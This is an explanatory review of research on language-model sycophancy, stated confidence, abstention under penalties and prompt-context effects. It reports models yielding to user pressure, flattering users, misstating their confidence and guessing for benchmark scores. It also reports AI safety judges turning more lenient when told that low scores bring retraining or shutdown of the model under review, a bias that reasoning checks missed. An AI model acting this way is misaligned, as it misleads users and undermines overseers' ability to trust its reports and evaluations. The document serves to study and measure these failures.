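These comparisons would be easier to interpret if the evaluator knew how much weight an opinion deserved. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind...*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) solved this by telling the model how accurate its adviser was. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, by asking it which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. After its first answer, the model received advice that the prompt attributed to another language model with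 a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

They measured *token-probability confidence*, which is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. Suppose the model is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The model's odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or 1.71, which is a confidence of 63%. If the adviser agrees, confidence should rise to 90%.

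When the researchers hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx", disagreement reduced Gemma's confidence, on average, 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would, while agreement raised it only 1.1 times as much. At the average rate for disagreement, the model in the example would fall from 80% to about 37% and switch answers. An adviser with 50% accuracy provides no evidence on a question with two options, yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

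Showing Gemma its own first answer had the opposite effect. Gemma switched after contrary advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but 39% of the time when it was visible. With no advice, a visible first answer left the model about 21 points more confident than it should have been. This effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, so Gemma wasn't just copying whatever answer the prompt contained.

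An evaluator who asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation measures the combined effect of two biases that partly cancel out. The model may give too much weight to the disagreement and too much weight to its earlier answer. If it keeps that answer, it may have good reasons, or it may just be repeating what it wrote before. Putting the challenge in a new conversation, without the first answer, removes the second bias.

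The adviser in this study was another AI model, so giving its advice too much weight isn't sycophancy toward a user. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential in general. But they argue that sycophancy alone can't explain the results, because it should also have exaggerated the effect of advice that agreed with the model's answer.

### Choosing questions on which the user knows nothing special

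Another way to control for evidence is to ask about topics on which an ordinary user is unlikely to know more than the model, such as whether daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) used 349 such claims. For each, two language models wrote 32 prompts expressing attitudes from doubtful to convinced, and the researchers dropped any prompt that seemed to contain new evidence.

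Other models then judged how much support each prompt and each reply expressed by estimating what its writer would consider a fair price for a bet that paid $1 if the claim was true. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds against the prompt's, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means the model's expressed support moves a fifth as far as the user's.

Among flagship models in August 2026, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. At a score of 28, if a user's stated confidence rose from 50% to 80%, the model's reply would move from a neutral 50% to about 60%.

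Every model deferred more when the user set it a task instead of discussing the claim. The flagships' scores rose to between 17 and 70, and Claude Fable 5's rose to 19. At a score of 70, the same change in the user's confidence would move the model from 50% to about 73%. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. So a founder who asks whether a launch will succeed may get a more independent view than one who asks for a hiring plan to meet demand after a successful launch.

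The exact scores depend on which model wrote the prompts. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts from one of the two prompt-writing models than from the other, although the ranking barely changed. Claude Fable 5's score of about zero is therefore probably an average of slight deference on one set of prompts and slight contrariness on the other.

### Resisting pressure without resisting evidence

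A model could pass most sycophancy tests by ignoring everything users tell it. To catch this, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-turn test. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks whether the model is sure. Giving in counts as *unsupported yielding*. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a reference note that supports the right one, and correcting itself counts as *rational updating*. In another version, the user presents the same note as their own claim, beginning with "I think".

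| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it after the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

These are averages over four sets of questions. Both Llama models were more likely to give up a right answer under pressure than to correct a wrong one after seeing evidence. All four models also gave the same evidence less weight when it came from the user than when it came from a reference note, which is hard to explain if they were only pleasing the user. The difference may be sensible, because a reference note sounds more reliable than a user's opinion.

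The yielding rates probably include some reasonable changes of mind. A model that gives the right answer a 40% chance and the user's answer 35% may reasonably switch after even a weak hint. Shapira and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep their correct answers under pressure, using *direct preference optimization*, which teaches a model to favour one of two possible replies. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1's unsupported yielding by 33 points but also reduced its rational updating by about 50. Training the same model to update raised its updating after a reference note by 15 points on maths problems, but also raised its yielding by 12.

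Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, each pairing one of four models with one of four question sets. The other four cases all involved Qwen3, which rarely yielded before the training and yielded more after it. In nine of the 12 cases where yielding fell, at least one of the two updating rates also fell. Even training for both goals together failed to improve both in seven of the 16 cases.

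Training can sometimes avoid this trade-off. On questions about obscure facts, training Llama 3.1 to resist pressure cut its yielding by 42 points and raised both updating rates by about ten. But yielding and updating may share parts of the network. When Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 weights chosen using only examples of sycophancy, two small models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

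Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted the same suggestion from a trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, even though half of the suggestions were correct. A test of sycophancy alone would put Opus far ahead without showing that it also rarely followed the trustworthy source. Instructions to resist the user's opinion also reduced the influence of other sources, although the instructions mentioned only the user.

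Training can also have the side effect of making a model give more weight to third parties' opinions. Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama to give posteriors that fitted its own earlier probabilities. They measured the user effect as how much further the model moved toward an opinion when it came from the user rather than a third party. With one training method, this effect fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the effect of a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657. Compared with its answer when nobody gave an opinion, the model still moved by 0.776 toward the user, down from 1.161. It had mostly stopped treating users differently from other people, but it still gave users' opinions a lot of weight.

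An evaluator checking whether a fix has worked should therefore test justified changes as well as unjustified ones. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, proposes a related check of whether an intervention against sycophancy also makes a model agree less with true statements.

### Asking again without the user

When a model changes its answer to agree with a user, its belief may have changed, or it may only be telling the user what they want to hear. Social psychologists call these *private acceptance* and *public compliance*. An obvious way to tell them apart is to ask the question again in a new conversation, leaving out the user's opinion.

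This works less well for a model than for a person. A conversation doesn't change a model's parameters, so in a new one the model will usually return to its original answer whether the user persuaded it or only pressured it. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* describes models that state a fact correctly when asked neutrally and disavow it as soon as a user disagrees. That contrast alone doesn't show whether the user's words changed what the model believed or only what it was willing to say.

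A better test gives the model the information in the founder's opinion without presenting it as the founder's. The model could forecast the plan's success three times: from the plan alone, with the founder's opinion added, and with an unsigned note instead saying that someone who knows the product expects success. If the forecasts are 60%, 75% and 66%, about six points come from the information and nine from the founder's presence in the conversation. The note might still hint at what the user thinks, as Emma's opinion did, but the hint should be weaker if someone other than the founder appears to be asking.

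Shapira and colleagues came close to this by telling the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only a private grader would see it. Separate checks confirmed that the models understood the difference and could act on it, for example by choosing an option that earned points only if the user received the message. The user's false claim had about the same influence in both conditions.

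This is evidence against a calculated attempt to please, since a model that adjusted its answers to please the user should have stopped when the user couldn't see them. It doesn't rule out a learned reflex to agree, which could operate whether or not the user could see the answers. The instructions may also have weakened the motive to please in both conditions, because they said that only factual accuracy counted and that the user's approval had no effect on the models' score. And the user's claim was still in the prompt, so the models could still have used it as information about the right answer.

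This kind of reflex might change the model's answer as well as how the model presents it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the user's opinion enters the computation before the model retrieves an answer and biases which answer it retrieves. If so, the model may have no unspoken correct answer for a private question to uncover.

Private questions can reveal more influence than public statements do. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had groups of ten AI agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents kept arguing for the same false answer. After every round, the researchers also questioned each of the other agents privately, without showing its reply to the group.

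Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended up giving the false answer in private. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7%. Earlier studies of AI groups mostly found the reverse, with agents agreeing in public while keeping their own view in private.

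Agents that still gave the true answer in private endorsed the false one in only 2.3% of their turns in the discussion. The gap between what agents said in the discussion and what they answered in private arose mainly because agents that had adopted the false answer often hedged or didn't mention it. An evaluator who read only the discussion would have missed most of its effect on the private answers.

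Each private question, though, included the last five rounds of discussion and asked for an answer based on both the agent's knowledge and what the group had said. The false answers may therefore show what the agents concluded from the discussion, not what they would say without it. Comparing them with answers to the same question plus a neutral summary of the arguments would show how much they depended on the other agents' repeated insistence.

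Moral judgments seem to depend more than factual answers on whether the model is answering the user. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' replies to users with their independent evaluations. All seven gave significantly different judgments in the two settings, and they changed from blaming the user in the evaluation to excusing them in the reply more often than the reverse. This looks more like compliance than the factual results do. But advising someone is a different task from judging them, and some of the softening may be ordinary tact.

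### Sycophancy when no fact is at issue

*Social sycophancy* is excessive approval of a user's actions, feelings or view of themselves. There is often no right answer to check it against, so researchers compare models with people. Cheng (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments (1,604 participants in total), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, participants also preferred the flattering models, even when these gave bad advice, to more candid ones. Training on user ratings could therefore reinforce this behaviour too.

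A model that scores low on factual sycophancy may still flatter users in this way. Shapira and colleagues reduced factual sycophancy by disabling certain weights, but this had no consistent effect on exaggerated praise or approval. A model might give the founder an honest 60% for the launch and still praise the decision to turn down a buyer. If that praise makes the founder more certain, they may state a stronger opinion the next time they ask for a forecast. A model that gives weight to users' confidence could then raise its number without any new evidence about the launch.

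## Stated confidence when errors carry a penalty

A penalty for mistakes can raise or lower a model's stated confidence, whereas flattery moves it toward what the user hopes to hear. A model that has learned to avoid confident errors may say 80% when it believes 90%, while one that has learned never to leave a question blank may say 80% when it is guessing. To detect either habit, an evaluator needs to be able to measure confidence and to change the penalty without changing the question.

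### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose the founder asks when a rival's patent expires, and the model answers "2031". The evaluator can ask the model how sure it is. Its written answer, which might be "90%", is its *verbal confidence*. The evaluator can also look up the probability the model gave to "2031" as its next word. This is its *token-probability confidence*, which might be 60%. Or the evaluator can ask the question in ten new conversations and count how often the model answers "2031", which might be seven times.

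Models state their confidence in text, so any habit that shapes a model's writing can also shape the confidence it states. Numerical ratings also tend to cluster. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 were 90 or higher. The numerical ratings correlated at only 0.13 with the ratings the model gave when it had to choose from five labels, from "certain" to "no idea".

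Token-probability confidence measures how likely certain words are, which can differ from how likely the model thinks a fact is. If the model divides its probability between "2031" and "in 2031", neither number shows its full confidence in the year. The probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five small open models and computed the probability of the same words after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence level. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, switching between these two prompts changed whether verbal or token-probability confidence looked better calibrated.

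Verbal confidence also varied for reasons unrelated to the facts. The models' stated confidence rose by 11 points when Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form instead of a less usual one, but by only six when they replaced another model's plausible wrong answer with the right one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a chat model is more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own rather than the user's, whereas flattery would make the model more confident in the user's answer.

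Repeated sampling measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, without asking it for a number that it could distort. For longer answers, the evaluator has to group the replies by meaning before counting them. But a model that makes the same mistake or echoes the user every time will look certain. Small samples also give a coarse measure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses three extra answers per question, so its agreement score can take only four values.

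### When an answer is worth the risk

Now suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that gives its answer a probability p of being right expects to earn

p − c(1 − p)

by answering. This is more than zero when p is above c/(1 + c). If c is 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%, and a penalty of 100 puts it just above 99%.

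The conversion is easy to get wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which recommends printing such thresholds in test instructions, pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 67%, so a model that is 70% sure should abstain according to the stated threshold but answer according to the penalty.

The penalty for a wrong answer affects whether a model should answer, but not when the patent expires, so an evaluator can test the model's stated confidence by changing the penalty. If a model is 80% sure the patent expires in 2031 and the penalty rises from 1 to 9, the model should decline to answer but still report 80% confidence in 2031.

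| What happens when the penalty rises | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model answers less often and states the same confidence | The penalty affects the decision but not the report |
| The stated confidence changes | The report is serving the penalty |
| Nothing changes | The model is ignoring the penalty, so the test says little about its honesty |

A model might lower its stated confidence to 60% to excuse not answering, or raise it to 95% to justify answering anyway.

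The evaluator has to ask for confidence on every question, including those the model declines to answer. Suppose the model is 60%, 80% and 95% sure of its answers to three questions, and the evaluator records its confidence only when it answers. With a penalty of 1, the model answers all three, and its average confidence is 78%. With a penalty of 9, it answers only the last, and the average rises to 95%, even though every report was honest.

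Changes in wording alone can shift stated confidence, so the two prompts should differ only in the value of c. A larger penalty might also lead the model to think for longer and change its mind for good reasons. Asking about an answer it has already written makes this less likely. Even then, the test will not detect a habit that is the same at every penalty.

### Models that ignore the penalty

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test with penalties from 0.1 to 100. As the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence barely changed, as it should, but their decisions barely changed either. They answered nearly every question even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 times the reward for a right answer, so the steady confidence is weak evidence of honesty.

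The failure was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. With penalties of 10 or more, ten models made choices consistent with their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, far below the 91% needed to justify answering at a penalty of 10, yet its choices matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When the researchers instead applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, every model's score improved but remained below zero, because the models had overstated their confidence and too many wrong answers still met the threshold.

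Other models often abstain regardless of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt stated a confidence threshold and scored abstentions so that answering had a higher expected score only above that threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% *lowered* abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

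A model that always abstains could still be honest if it thinks it is probably wrong about everything. One model, OLMo 3, treated 483 of the 500 questions as if it were less than 50% sure, and it got only 32% of those right when it had to answer. Moon found, though, that without the extra line, models declined to answer up to 40% of the questions at one threshold but answered those same questions at a stricter one, which no fixed belief can explain.

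Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so that they did not have to judge their own confidence. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but when they had to judge their own answers, they hardly changed how often they abstained.

The most capable models respond more to penalties. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and found that they abstained more often as the confidence threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, however, all four scored worse than if they had never answered.

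### A causal study of confidence and abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found a closer link between confidence and decisions. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded each model's token-probability confidence, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten categories to rate its confidence. The models could not yet abstain, so neither measure could reflect a decision about whether to answer.

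The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining and a warning to avoid errors. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, after getting 64% of them right when it had to answer. Its confidence from the first phase predicted which questions it would skip much better than question difficulty did. When its confidence was ten points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The prompt named no penalty, but a penalty of about 3.3 would put the threshold there.

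In the third phase, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on 25 questions where it was confident and 25 where it wasn't, then added or subtracted the average difference while giving it 500 other questions. It normally abstained on 28% of these. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. They estimated that 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

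This shows that the activity they changed affects abstention, but that activity may represent more than confidence. They identified "confident" questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with that of the abstention option, so the difference may partly represent a tendency to answer. Their measure of the shift in confidence also includes the probability of the abstention option, which largely determines whether the model abstains. The 67% is therefore probably too high.

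In the fourth phase, the models were prompted to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, and GPT-4o's first-phase confidence affected abstention about as much as the threshold did. But GPT-4o was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of only 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should never have abstained, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%.

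Verbal confidence also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token-probability confidence. But it was a worse predictor of whether an answer was right than token-probability confidence was, so the models' decisions about whether to abstain seem to depend partly on a self-assessment that isn't very accurate.

The fourth phase covers only half of the penalty test because the prompt told the models not to report their confidence ratings. It shows that decisions move with the threshold, but not whether stated ratings would have stayed the same. The token probabilities did change, and with the threshold in the prompt they mostly reflected the decision to answer or abstain. An evaluator who read them as beliefs would wrongly conclude that the instruction had changed the model's beliefs about the question. It is safer to measure confidence in a separate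 conversation that doesn't mention a threshold or penalty.

The results also depended on the choice of prompts and models. Gemma rarely abstained with the wording used for GPT-4o, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also dropped a Llama model that abstained only 4% of the time in the second phase. The study therefore shows that some models can use their confidence to decide whether to answer, which is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that models often don't.

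### Stated confidence and token probabilities in 30 models

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared verbal confidence with token-probability confidence in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Across individual questions in eight tasks, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135.

A low correlation can occur even if no motive is distorting the reports. If a model rates its confidence at 9 out of 10 for nearly everything, its ratings can't track small differences in probability. This bunching explained much of the pattern, particularly in models trained to follow instructions. Those models also had a larger average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, at 29 points compared with 19 for models without this training.

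The ratings still contained some information about which answers were correct. In a small test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. Taking the most common answer gave 73% accuracy, and weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised this to 78%.

They also added short remarks of praise or criticism before the questions to test whether a user's tone changes the stated confidence of three small models. For example, the user might say that the model's last answer was perfect or that it was full of mistakes.

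| Added to the prompt | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| An irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| An instruction to match its token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

Praise and criticism both raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the token probabilities. An irrelevant remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster raised confidence about as much as criticism did, so most of the rise may come from adding any unexpected text. Praise raised confidence 0.15 points more than the toaster remark, but the study tested each addition only against the original prompt, so this difference could be chance.

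The penalty test needs the same kind of control. If adding a sentence about penalties changes the model's confidence, the evaluator should check whether an irrelevant sentence of similar length has the same effect. Asking the model to be faithful to its own probabilities may not help, since that instruction made no significant difference here.

### Imaginary wagers

Bets are another way to penalize errors. In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models had answered each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In one condition, the three models said only yes or no. In the other, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 imaginary coins on each prediction, from a starting balance of a million, and won or lost the amount they bet.

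| Coins staked | Number of bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Betting didn't clearly make the predictions better. Accuracy was 81.5% with wagers and 79.1% without, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small study (p = 0.089). The models that bet did improve faster, from 75% accuracy in the first of four rounds to 87% in the last, while the others went from 79% to 82%. Both groups learned the results after each round, but only the models that bet saw their balance change.

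The size of the bets was informative, but part of the pattern may have arisen because the bettors could afford larger bets as their balances grew, and their predictions were improving over the same period. Predictions about the stronger group of models were also right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the weaker group, so large bets may mainly show that the bettors knew which models were strong.

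The payouts gave the models little reason to use a graded scale of stakes. To get the highest expected winnings at even odds, a model had to stake the maximum on its ten or so safest predictions in the first round and almost nothing on the rest. The models spread their coins more widely, perhaps out of caution or because they treated the stake as a confidence rating.

The study can't show whether models are more honest when they bet than when they state their confidence, because the models that didn't bet gave only yes or no answers. A third group that stated a percentage for each prediction would have provided the comparison. The coins were worth nothing, so even if wagers turned out to be more accurate, the reason could be their finer scale or the attention they draw to risk.

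### How grading rewards guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer. Because wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of GPQA, a widely used set of hard science questions that gives no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train or select models for high scores on such tests reward them for guessing.

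Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem begins earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Even if the text contains no errors, a model will make mistakes about facts that appear in it only once, such as an obscure person's birthday. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases, but grading on accuracy alone teaches it to guess.

This kind of grading also ignores any confidence the model states, so it doesn't reward the model for stating it honestly. Training on human preferences can also worsen calibration. Moon compared four families of models before and after this training. On multiple-choice questions, the gap between their confidence, measured by token probabilities, and their accuracy grew by about nine points, while their accuracy hardly changed.

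One remedy is for the test to state the penalty for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a single model could then be the best at every confidence threshold. Without a stated penalty, a model has to settle on one level of caution, which will be too high for some uses and too low for others.

### Training for calibration

A penalty can also be part of the training reward. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a reward with a threshold τ. A right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong answer scores −τ, and abstaining scores 0, so the average reward for answering is p − τ, where p is the probability that the answer is right.

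To reward honest confidence as well as good decisions, a developer could choose τ at random between 0 and 1 and count the answer only if the model's stated confidence r is above τ. Averaged over all values of τ, the reward is

½ × [correct − (r − correct)²]

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier penalty, so this reward combines a proper scoring rule with credit for being right.

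Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could write nonsense, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. With the combined reward, a model that honestly reports a probability p has an expected reward of p²/2, so it does best by giving the answer it considers most likely to be correct and stating its actual confidence.

Calibration training has had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples to state a confidence close to its estimated chance of being right. Two of the three trained versions learned to state 29% confidence in almost every answer. This improved their Brier score considerably, because the original model had stated near certainty about everything, but it was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5 7B, which learned to use 14 different confidence values. Keeping only the answers that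 met a 75% confidence threshold scored better than abstaining on every question.

Training a model to decide whether to answer gave fragile results. Moon trained OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it on others. It answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. At 75% it answered about 1%, but more than 93% when asked to keep its reply to a few words. In earlier work that Moon reviews, one model's decisions were insensitive to the stated threshold after reinforcement learning, and another's responded only weakly. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better when penalties were high.

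A developer can avoid relying on the model's decision about whether to answer by measuring its confidence and applying the threshold separately. Moon did this using the probability each model gave to its own answer being true, corrected with known results. At a threshold of 50%, the small models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. When left to decide with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7%. But a correction learned on one set of trivia questions failed on another, where it did worse than abstaining on everything at a threshold of 75%.

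Better calibration doesn't show that a motive is gone. The version of OLMo 3 that always said 29% was better calibrated only because it had stopped distinguishing between questions. Even a model with varied and perfectly calibrated reports can have a motive. Suppose it gives each of 100 launches a 70% chance of success. For 50 of them, it believes 60% but adds ten points because the founder is enthusiastic. For the other 50, it believes 80% but subtracts ten points because the founder is gloomy. If its beliefs are accurate, 30 launches in the first group and 40 in the second succeed. That is 70 of the 100, which matches the reports even though each one was ten points away from what the model believed.

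A proper scoring rule would penalise these shifts during training, but only if the training questions included enthusiastic and gloomy founders. A model trained on trivia with no user opinions could become well calibrated there and still encourage founders as much as before. To check, an evaluator could group the launches by the founder's attitude and compare success rates, which would be 60% and 80% in this example.

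## Changing the pressure and the stated purpose

Grouping launches by the founder's attitude works only once the outcomes are known. An evaluator can look for the same shift sooner by giving a model the same launch plan several times and changing only a sentence about who is asking, what the forecast is for or what will happen as a result of it. An honest forecast should stay the same across these versions because they all contain the same evidence about the launch.

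Here are some invented results from such a test.

| Sentence added to the plan | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| "The forecast will go on blue paper." | 63% |
| "A high forecast will save ten jobs." | 71% |
| "A high forecast will cost ten jobs." | 55% |

The sentence about saving jobs raises the forecast by 11 points, but only eight of those points come from the consequence it describes. The sentence about blue paper raises the forecast by three points, even though it gives the model no reason to prefer a high number. The last row is a check that the direction of the consequence matters. If both sentences about jobs had raised the forecast to 71%, the model would probably have been reacting to the mention of jobs, or to high stakes in general.

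The evaluator also needs to know how much the forecast varies when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of six points. With 20 answers per version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the blue-paper effect could easily be due to chance. With 100 answers per version, the standard error falls to about 0.8.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) uses this kind of baseline. It describes the same risk to a model as either a chance of gain or a chance of loss, then compares how often the two wordings produce different answers with how often repeating the same prompt does. Rewording mostly shifted answers to or from "uncertain". Stating both probabilities, such as a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure, reduced the disagreement to about the level seen with repeated prompts.

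The added sentence could itself be evidence about the outcome, and this is the hardest thing to check. A company that would cut ten jobs because of one forecast may be unstable, which could be a good reason to lower the forecast. The evaluator could separately ask the model how likely a company would be to write that sentence before a success and before a failure. Or the prompt could say that a coin toss decided the consequence, so that the consequence reveals nothing about the company.

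*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) shows how this problem can arise even with a good control. A language model assessed business models with the sentence "Peter Thiel backs this model" added, or the same sentence with Elon Musk's name or an unknown person's. The famous names raised the ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. The unknown name controls for the effect of adding an endorsement, much as a third party's opinion does in sycophancy tests. A successful investor's support may be real evidence about a business, but the study treats the whole rise as contamination.

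### Telling a judge what its verdict will do

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this type. They collected 1,520 AI answers, ranging from safe to openly harmful, and had three language models judge each one "safe" or "unsafe". The judges worked under four sets of standing instructions. One set described no consequences. Each of the others described one: retraining of the model under review for low scores, its permanent shutdown for low scores, or its deployment to millions of users for high scores.

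On average, the judges became slightly more lenient under all three consequences. The largest shift on the main set of questions came from a version of DeepSeek-R1, which labeled 33.1% of subtly harmful answers unsafe when no consequence was mentioned and 23.3% when told that high scores led to deployment. But on a second set of questions, the same judge's rate rose from 34.9% to 37.2% under the same instruction. Gupta and colleagues report an average shift of about three points, but their detailed results for these two sets average between one and two. Part of the shift may be noise, because each judge rated each answer only once per instruction and DeepSeek-R1's outputs were partly random.

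The researchers expected the deployment instruction to make judges stricter, since approving an unsafe model would now harm more people. They suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a judge avoid conflict. But in all three cases a high score helps the model under review, by sparing it from retraining, sparing it from shutdown, or getting it deployed, so a judge that favoured other models would also be lenient every time. Telling judges that high scores lead to shutdown would help separate these explanations. Adding an irrelevant instruction of similar length would show whether any added text has the same effect.

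A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in 4,560 pieces of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the search may have failed, because its keywords included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", and it is surprising that none of them appeared in thousands of discussions of harmful answers.

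### Telling a model what its answer is for

A stated purpose can shift an answer even without a threat or reward. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. The model rated the company's business sentiment from −1 to 1. A second version of the prompt kept the same transcript and question but added a sentence saying that the rating would later help predict the company's stock return for that month.

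The calls came from large US companies between 2022 and 2024. Each month, Cao and colleagues ranked the companies by rating and calculated how much more the top fifth earned than the bottom fifth. They did this separately for months before and after October 2023, the model's *knowledge cutoff* (the date when its training data ended).

| Monthly return of top fifth minus bottom fifth | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
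|---|---|---|
| Purpose stated | 1.55% | 2.27% |
| Purpose not stated | 1.07% | 2.24% |
| Difference | 0.48 points | 0.03 points |

The extra sentence improved the model's ratings only for transcripts from before the training cutoff, when the model could have learned in training what later happened to the companies. The sentence therefore seems to have led the model to use what it remembered about later events, which is no help in real forecasting. If it had made the model read the transcripts more carefully, the ratings should also have been better after the cutoff.

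GPT-5's written reasoning gives a more direct example. Cao and colleagues asked the model to rate First Republic Bank for April 2023, just before regulators seized the bank on May 1. When told the purpose, the model mentioned the coming failure in its reasoning and rated the bank −0.55. When not told the purpose, it discussed only the call and gave a rating of 0.3.

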